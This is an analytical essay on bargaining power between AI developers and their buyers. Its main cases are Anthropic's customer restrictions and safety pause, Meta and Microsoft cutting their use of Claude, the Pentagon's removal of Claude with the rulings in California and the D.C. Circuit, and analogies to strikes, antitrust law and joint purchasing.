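Developers also refuse customers because of where they or their owners are based. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places outside its list of supported countries, about two weeks after warning users. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in places it did not support, wherever the companies operated. It cited legal, regulatory and security risks, including the risk that a government could force those companies to share data. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

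A subsidiary in Singapore cannot change its Chinese parent to satisfy Anthropic, so the rule is not bargaining, and it loses Anthropic sales. The rule does hinder Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, but it also applies to companies that do not, which favours the security explanation. A customer in a region that a supplier might exclude would lose about as much whatever the supplier's motive.

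### Withholding new models for safety

A supplier can withhold AI labour that customers expect but have never had. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Six days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

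Several facts support the safety explanation. Anthropic asked its customers for nothing in return for new models. It gives up revenue while the pause lasts and risks losing ground to competitors that have not paused. The announcement also went further than Mowshowitz expected, since a month earlier he had read Anthropic's S-1 as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. The public gains if a dangerous model stays out of criminals' hands, even though paying customers go without a better product.

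A supplier can use a safety limit as leverage more easily if it makes exceptions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and a supplier can have good reasons to give such a model first to people who defend computer systems. But if two banks need it equally and only the one that signs a larger contract gets it, the supplier is selling a safety exception. Published criteria for choosing partners would make that easier to spot.

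### What a gap between internal and public models would do

If every insurer has to use the public model, they all miss out on some improvement during a pause, but none falls behind the others. Customers who compete with the developer could fall behind it, because the developer might use its internal model to make a better or cheaper product.

Suppose a company uses a public model to review code for a client. The service is worth $100 to the client and costs the company $70 to provide. The model's developer uses its stronger internal model to offer a service worth $120 that costs $60 to provide. If the developer charges $85, the client gains $35. The company would have to charge $65 to match that, which is less than its costs. The developer can therefore win the client without raising its token price or cutting the company's supply. It makes $25 on the sale, so it comes out ahead unless it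 was earning more than that from the tokens the company bought to serve the client.

The company could switch to another developer, but that helps little if the others also keep their best models to themselves. It might do better by offering something that depends less on the model, such as knowledge of a client's old systems. The company could lose out even if the developer withheld its model for good safety reasons, because the developer could still use the model internally for other purposes.

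It therefore matters whether the developer sells anything made with the model it calls too dangerous to release. Using the model only to test safeguards would give little commercial advantage. Using it to write the developer's products would give more, and using it to train the next model might give the most. Amodei said that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait shortens its head start slightly, but the company can still use the model afterwards. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so internal use has risks for the public as well as for competitors.

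### How buyers have pushed back

Some of the largest buyers are reducing their dependence. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported in autumn 2026 that Meta and Microsoft were cutting their employees' use of Claude. According to IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, Microsoft's executives had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Anthropic's models for internal use, and the company later cut the budget by more than a third. Microsoft had already begun in May to cancel most of its direct Claude Code licences and move engineers to GitHub's own tool, according to Angelo's *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (2026).

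At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000 in 2026. Meta had dismissed about a tenth of its staff in the spring, which would account for roughly 6,000 of the drop if users were dismissed at the same rate as other staff. Many of the others probably moved to Meta's own tools, one of which had over 30,000 users. Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $3,500 per remaining user, a rate of about $1.4 billion a year. The remaining users may have been those with the heaviest or most demanding work. The fall in users is therefore a poor measure of how far Meta has reduced its dependence.

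Both companies can make such cuts because they build their own models and tools, whereas an ordinary insurer has no in-house model to switch to. Both also have a reason to promote their own tools even if Claude is better value. Google bars most of its employees from Claude Code on security grounds, though 虎嗅网 notes that some of Google's AI teams still use it.

Customers of this size matter to Anthropic, though it has become less exposed to any single one. According to McEachran, its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. None supplied more than 10%, whereas two unnamed customers had each supplied 12% in 2025.

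A buyer without its own model can switch to a rival supplier. CodeRabbit, which reviews code for other companies and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, went from buying mostly from Anthropic to using OpenAI as its main supplier within six months. Parekh links the switch to OpenAI halving its prices on new models for customers who bought through intermediaries. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic's firm stance on discounts as an opportunity for OpenAI.

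Annual renewals gave more customers a chance to resist. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* (November 2026), Palazzolo reported hearing many accounts of large customers renegotiating with model developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to obtain larger commitments, which some of these customers were unwilling to make. Such accounts can't show how common refusal was, or whether customers feared lock-in or had bought more than they needed. Even a satisfied customer has reason not to commit to today's price when prices are falling quickly.

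Spending data are consistent with buyers bargaining harder, though they don't prove it. Kharazian found that token spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October. The share of those businesses paying for products from Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, rose by 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3%. A third serious competitor would improve every buyer's outside option, including that of buyers who never switch. But about 1% of businesses provided 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic received from Ramp's customers, so the suppliers have most reason to make concessions to these very large buyers.

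## A test case: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

Meta and Microsoft cut their use of Claude gradually and kept buying it. In February 2026, after a dispute over two clauses in Anthropic's terms of use, the US government decided to remove Claude from the military altogether, including from classified systems that had no other model. Both sides went to court, so the public record of their bargaining is unusually full. "The Pentagon" here means the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

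### How a contract clause became a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through the company's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Claude was the only model in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

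Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new use of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

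Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

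Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, however, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft contract with the words "I think we are very close here". A memorandum of 5 March ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Michael and Amodei did not reach an agreement.

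### What each side could withhold

Anthropic could withhold less from the Pentagon than most suppliers of a closed model can from their customers. It could close Belo's accounts at once because Belo used Claude on machines that Anthropic controlled. The Pentagon ran Claude in its own systems, where Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

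Anthropic therefore could not stop the Pentagon's work during the dispute. It could refuse a new contract, withhold later versions of Claude, or go to court if the Pentagon broke the terms. It did not threaten to use the Pentagon's reliance on Claude in this way, and it offered to keep supplying the model at nominal cost during the transition.

The Pentagon still had some reason to worry about interference. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás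 Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and the court records show no attempt to stop it. But a commander who needs an exception during an operation may not have time to wait for a company to answer.

The Pentagon also stood to lose its only model for classified work during what a court later called an "active military conflict". It could keep using the copies it had, but they would gradually fall behind newer models. This matters more for armed forces, whose opponents may be using newer models, than for an insurer, which could keep settling claims with an old model for a long time because the claims would not get any harder.

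Losing the contract itself would cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue in the year to September 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

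The company made this estimate while asking a court for help, so it may be high. Such a threat still matters, because in the exit model with an equal split, every dollar that a failed deal costs the supplier lowers the price by 50 cents. A loss of $2 billion would lower it by $1 billion, five times the most that the contract could pay. A supplier that cared only about this year's profit would have given up the two restrictions.

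Anthropic said that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. It may also have wanted to protect its reputation with other customers and its own staff, or expected the courts to block most of the punishment. A court did so on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth's announcement. The court records do not show how much weight Anthropic gave each reason.

Anthropic asked for no better terms than the Pentagon had already accepted, so its position was not hold-up. The Pentagon demanded a change after Anthropic had built Claude Gov, its special models for national security customers. This is a little like the publisher in Klein and colleagues' example, who pushes down the rent once the owner has installed the press. But most of Anthropic's investment was in general models that it could sell to other customers. The threat to its other business put Anthropic under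 much more pressure than the money it had spent on Claude Gov did.

### How long the move took

Trump and Hegseth both allowed about six months for the transition, and the 180 days in the memorandum ran out on 1 September. The move took roughly seven months, so these deadlines were only slightly too short, though they came from officials who wanted Claude gone and might easily have been unrealistic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Michael told journalists on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete. He expected to finish by the end of the month, and an official statement in October said that the Pentagon's use of Claude had ended.

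The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say what he was counting. If he was counting programs, the most-used one could have been in the remaining 10%. The figure also does not measure cost. A buyer can often shorten a move by paying more people to work on it, so seven months does not measure how hard the work was.

Accounts also conflict over the Maven Smart System, the military data and intelligence software that Palantir supplies. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources disputed his account. He was defending the decision to remove Claude, so he had a reason to make the move look easy. The anonymous sources may have motives of their own, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified system to see who is right. The two sides may also mean different things by "moved", because a new model can be available in a system before everyone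 has stopped using the old one. Until there is better evidence, Maven is a poor example of how quickly a military can change models.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He did not cite a test, and he may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older Claude, since the department was removing Anthropic's products. In that case, users could prefer the replacement even if Anthropic's latest model was better.

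Another official complained anonymously to Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of API access. Users also could not build agents there or connect the AI to an email inbox. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so the complaint does not contradict what Michael said about the classified replacements. The complaint was also about the software around the models, so installing Claude on GenAI.mil would not have solved the problem. A different official used GenAI.mil for everything possible and refused to look at staff work that had not been through AI at least once.

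The Pentagon had advantages that the insurer in the earlier examples would lack. It could run its existing copies of Claude while it tested the alternatives, so Anthropic could not force it to rush. It also approves its own suppliers. Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months, so a new supplier starting the same process could not have been ready within 180 days. The Pentagon must have used companies that were already well advanced in the process, or sped the process up.

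The Pentagon also passed some of the cost on to its contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products that contained Claude in order to keep their military contracts. Even if the Pentagon's own spending were public, it would therefore understate the total cost of removing Claude. The insurer would find it harder to pass on its costs, because many of its brokers would send their business to other insurers if it ordered them to replace their AI systems at their own expense.

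Other agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It was only then starting an inventory that a careful institution would make in advance. These differences suggest that the Pentagon depended on Claude more than most agencies did, although handling secret data would have slowed the Pentagon down anyway.

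### The California ruling

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, covers national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this section in California, along with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

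Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. The restrictions had been in place for two years without any official calling them a security risk. Hegseth first raised that possibility after the dispute became public, and announced the punishment the day after Amodei published his refusal.

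The judge also rejected the Pentagon's technical argument. In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although the rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

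The government also did not behave as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. After the designation, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful model for finding software vulnerabilities. The order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. The judge called the government's reasoning an "empty invocation of national security".

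The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But many companies had begun to reconsider their use of Claude before the court suspended the ban. A state can therefore do damage, at least for a few weeks, with an order it cannot defend in court.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under this law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic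 was then excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 suggests that this narrower exclusion did not seriously harm the company.

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. In its view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

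The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch Claude off remotely. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

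The argument about new versions describes dependence on a closed model well. Judge Lin's evidence shows that the Pentagon could refuse any version that failed its tests, which protects it against surprises. But the developer still decides which versions to offer. If every later version had a restriction the Pentagon disliked, it would have to accept the restriction, keep an ageing model or change supplier.

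But this is true of every closed model, so it does not explain why Anthropic was a special risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the same could be said of its competitors' models. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her argument more on trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That is a more specific reason, although Anthropic had been removing restrictions during the negotiations.

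Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after acts such as sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, so she read the word as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think Congress meant it to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

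CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling will create uncertainty for every technology company that sells to the military. CCIA is a trade association for such companies and supported Anthropic in the case, so it is not neutral. But the risk follows fairly directly from the majority's definition, because most suppliers restrict how customers may use their products.

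The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower than the 2018 law. But the courts disagree about motive. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The courts also considered somewhat different evidence, because she was also reviewing Trump's order and the ban on contractors.

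On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could keep using its new suppliers.

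### Weak dependence or state power

The Pentagon's best argument is that it cannot let a company decide which lawful operations its systems will support. Writing for a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Soldiers would have to plan around restrictions that a supplier might interpret differently or extend in its next contract. Elected officials and courts also answer to the public for military decisions in a way that Anthropic's managers do not.

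Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have avoided the dispute by buying another model. The company had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that a government does not need extraordinary powers to leave a vendor. If the government punishes suppliers that state their limits in advance, others may hide their models' weaknesses to protect their contracts. The public would then be less likely to learn that a model is too unreliable for a lethal task.

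Neither argument settles how much the Pentagon depended on Claude. The evidence for weak dependence is that the Pentagon replaced Claude, the only model in its classified cloud, within about seven months, during a conflict, and that Michael, its technology chief, says users prefer the result. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael also said that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, since any developer can fall behind.

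The Pentagon arguably relied on exceptional state power, because few buyers could have left on the same terms. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. An ordinary customer that insulted its supplier and cancelled the contract could not count on six more months of service. The Pentagon could also draw on public money and make its contractors change their products.

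The evidence best supports a mixture of the two. The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude in the short term, which is why Trump gave it six months while telling other agencies to stop immediately. Over seven months it depended much less, because rival models could do enough of the work. State power made the move easier and allowed the government to punish Anthropic, but it would have helped little without those rivals. A large company with its own copies of a model and a second supplier ready might manage a similar move, though it would have to pay for everything itself.

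Even the state's power had limits. Anthropic kept the two restrictions despite threats worth billions of dollars, and the government was discussing Mythos with the company less than two months after Trump said the government would never do business with it again. The Pentagon could find another model for most of its work, but the government still wanted to deal with Anthropic on finding software vulnerabilities, where the company had something exceptional to offer.

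## What strikes and joint purchasing can teach

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. Strikers also risk being replaced, and an employer that can find replacements has little reason to give in. Unions have long experience of this problem. Buyers have the opposite problem when each matters too little to a supplier to get better terms on its own.

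### Two sources of a striker's power

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes associational power, which workers get from organising, from structural power, which they get from their place in the economy. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003) divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have *marketplace* power when their employer would struggle to replace them, for example because their skills are scarce or unemployment is low. They have *workplace* power when stopping their part of a tightly connected process would disrupt other parts.

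A supplier of AI labour can have either kind of power. If a model finds software vulnerabilities that no other model can, as Mythos 5 may, its developer has marketplace power. An ordinary model can give its developer workplace power. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples cannot pay any claim until a fraud screen has cleared it. The screen's supplier could then stop every payment unless the insurer's old rules-based program took over, even though claims handling takes far more labour than screening.

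The strike at General Motors (GM) in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37 succeeded at such a point. According to American Heritage's *Shut The Goddam Plant!* (2026), the United Automobile Workers had signed up only about a tenth of GM's workers in the city, but had concentrated on two factories that made car bodies. Stopping those two and a third in Cleveland, where a strike had begun two days earlier, could halt 75% of GM's car production. The Flint strikers stayed inside the plants, so GM could not bring in replacements. At one point only 90 people were holding the larger plant. GM made 60,000 cars in January instead of the planned 224,000, and 151 in the first ten days of February.

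After 44 days GM agreed not to deal with any other workers' organisation for six months at the 17 plants that had gone on strike, which gave the union time to recruit. GM had seen the danger too late. The Flint strike began on the evening workers learned that the company was loading railway wagons with the dies that stamped out body panels, to send them to other factories. The strikers also had political help, because Michigan's governor would not use troops to enforce a court order to leave the plants.

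American air traffic controllers had scarce skills and much of the economy depended on their work, yet their strike of August 1981 failed. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the NTSB, the US transport safety agency. The system could still handle 75% to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* explains that the authorities and the airlines had made detailed plans long before, because the union had a history of slowdowns. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff restored traffic to three-quarters of its normal level within two days. The strike was illegal, and President Reagan dismissed 11,345 people who ignored his order to return. The union lost its legal status that October.

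The government had prepared its fallback capacity before the strike, while GM was still moving its dies when the workers stopped. An institution that wants to know how much power a supplier has at a given point in its work should therefore look first at how long it would take to get an alternative running there. The controllers' case also shows that the replacement need not be complete. Airlines cut their schedules and passengers put up with it, much as an insurer might settle urgent claims and leave the rest.

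### One supplier, one decision

Workers have to overcome a free-rider problem to strike together. Suppose a strike at a firm with 1,000 employees would cost each striker $2,000 in lost pay and, if it succeeded, bring every employee $5,000, including those who kept working. If one more striker raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, joining gains that person $5 on average and costs $2,000. Unions counter this with strike pay, loyalty and social pressure. One of the Flint strikers wrote to his wife that he would "look pretty yellow" if he didn't stick with the others.

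A supplier of AI labour has no such problem, since its managers can stop every copy of a model by a single decision. It can also stop serving one customer while it goes on serving the rest. But it has to bear the cost of stopping. At the $50 million price in the earlier example, developer A earns $30 million a year from the insurer above its running costs, or $120,000 per working day. If A withdrew its model from all three functions that use it, the two sides would lose roughly the following:

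| Length of stoppage | A's loss | The insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 working days | $840,000 | $230,000 |
| 10 working days | $1.2 million | $2.5 million |

Supplier A would lose more than the insurer at first, because the insurer can catch up on a week's claims without missing its deadlines. A factory with a full warehouse has the same advantage over its strikers. Only a supplier that could hold out until the insurer began missing deadlines would gain from a stoppage, and it might owe damages if it stopped in the middle of a contract.

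The larger cost to A would come afterwards. An insurer that has been through one stoppage has a strong reason to spend $40 million on moving to a rival, which would cost A $30 million a year in lost revenue. The controllers' union made a similar mistake when it struck against an employer willing to replace its members permanently. Cutting off every customer at once would be far worse for a supplier. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $96 million a day in the year to September 2026, and it would still have to pay most of its computing bills during a stoppage.

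### Suppliers together

Suppliers could reduce the risk of being replaced by stopping work together, as strikers do. In the exit model, where failed talks end the relationship, an insurer with no switching cost pays supplier A $30 million a year, because a rival would serve it on good terms. If all suppliers withdrew together and the insurer had no other fallback, the price under the same formula would be $60 million.

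American law generally allows workers in private companies to jointly withhold what they sell, but forbids companies to do the same. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce", and later laws protect most strikes in private industry. AI labour is a commodity like any other, so those who sell it are subject to the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without weighing their benefits, as they do with price-fixing.

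Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law in California on 18 September 2026. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this would make paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini worth less. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down for the sake of safety, and the heads of the other three companies said publicly that day that they agreed. The subscribers want to represent all paying users in the United States. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

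The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between developers, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. These remarks can support either side. If Amodei was asking for a waiver, he had probably not yet made a deal that needed one, but his request also shows he knew such a deal might be illegal. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and several executives publicly saying they like an idea may not amount to one.

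The companies' best defence is that a safety pact restricts output to prevent harm to people who may not be customers, whereas a cartel restricts it so that its members can charge more. No developer can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. A slowdown would leave existing models on sale, so the insurer could go on handling claims as before.

This defence has two difficulties. First, the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in 1978 from an association of engineers, who had argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Second, outsiders have much less reason to take the companies' word for their motives if all the leading developers slow down together, because none of them loses customers to the others and all of them save on computing. When Anthropic delayed its own training run in November, it risked losing customers to rivals, which is a good reason to believe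 that its motive was safety.

American officials have not taken up AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had called his narrow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way of organising safety talks.

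Lawyers disagree about how much an exemption would add. Before the suit, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several lawful ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

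Developers that share a test for dangerous abilities can each still decide what to sell and when, but if they agree on a date before which nobody will release a new model, they have limited output, whatever their reasons. A government could set such a date and would answer to the public for it, so developers that want a joint delay have a safer route than a private agreement.

### When buyers gain by joining together

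Buyers who bargain as a group can get a better or worse price than they would separately. *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* (Chipty and Snyder, 1999) shows that the result depends on how the supplier's loss grows as more buyers leave. Joining together strengthens the buyers' position if losing all of them would cost the supplier more per buyer than losing one, and weakens it if losing all of them would cost less per buyer.

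Suppose that A serves four insurers like the one in the earlier examples, each with a switching cost of $40 million, and has no computing to spare. Other customers are waiting, and A would earn $25 million a year from each one it took on in an insurer's place. An insurer that bargains alone assumes that the other three will stay. In the exit model with an equal split, each insurer's price in millions of dollars would be:

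| Customers waiting | Price if the insurers bargain separately | Price if they bargain together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Suppose four insurers buy AI labour from A, which has one other customer waiting. A can replace any one insurer, so each pays the higher price when it bargains alone. But A cannot replace all four with one customer, so they can bargain for a lower price as a group. They lose this advantage if A could replace all of them or none of them. Buyers of AI labour therefore have least to gain from joining together in a slump or in a severe shortage, even though a shortage may be when they most want to.

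A group can even end up paying more than its members would separately. Suppose that nobody is waiting, and that A spends $40 million a year on a version of its model for insurers, which it would drop only if all four left. Losing one insurer would save A nothing, so each pays $50 million when they bargain separately. Losing all four would save A $10 million per insurer, so when they bargain together, A can use that saving to push the price up to $55 million each. AI development involves large fixed costs of this kind, so any group that makes up most of a developer's business faces this risk.

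Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2021), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, tested the theory on 72 people in a laboratory. In each market, one seller faced two buyers who wanted one unit each and a third who wanted two. In one version, the seller's four units cost 0, 5, 15 and 60 to make. The theory predicts that a small buyer would have to cover the cost of the last unit, 60, and the large buyer the average cost of the last two, 37.5 per unit. Large buyers bid 12% less per unit than small ones, about a third of the predicted gap. When each unit cost the same, or later units cost less, the large buyers' bids were practically no lower.

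Evidence from real markets is mixed. Chipty and Snyder inferred from advertising revenue that merging gave cable television companies no bargaining advantage, and that they probably merged to become more efficient. But Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimated that large distributors such as Comcast pay about 25% less for programmes than smaller ones. Chipty and Snyder had no data on the prices buyers paid, so the later estimate is the better guide to discounts, though it doesn't show that the mechanism in the theory causes them. Inderst and Montez, in *Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations*, argue that a buyer's size makes the buyer and its supplier more dependent on each other. In their model, a large buyer pays more per unit than a small one if buyers are weak bargainers.

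Large buyers also have advantages that these models leave out. They can threaten to make the product themselves, as Meta and Microsoft did with their own programming tools. According to Normann and colleagues, studies of particular industries found discounts for large buyers where suppliers competed, but not where there was only one supplier. With three leading developers, a group of insurers might get a good deal by promising all its business to the developer that makes the best offer. Its members could also split the one-time costs of switching, such as security checks on a new supplier. But like a union, the group has to keep its members from leaving when the supplier offers one of them a private discount, and a very large group may face antitrust problems.

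### Two groups of buyers

Universities have bargained in groups with Elsevier, a large publisher of scientific journals. The ten campuses of the University of California, which produce nearly a tenth of American research, broke off talks with it in February 2019, and Elsevier cut off their access to new articles that July. A settlement in March 2021 restored access and made the university's articles free for anyone to read. In Germany, about 200 institutions had let their contracts lapse by the time Elsevier cut them off in July 2018. They waited until September 2023 for a national agreement, under which they pay €2,550 for each article they publish in most of the journals.

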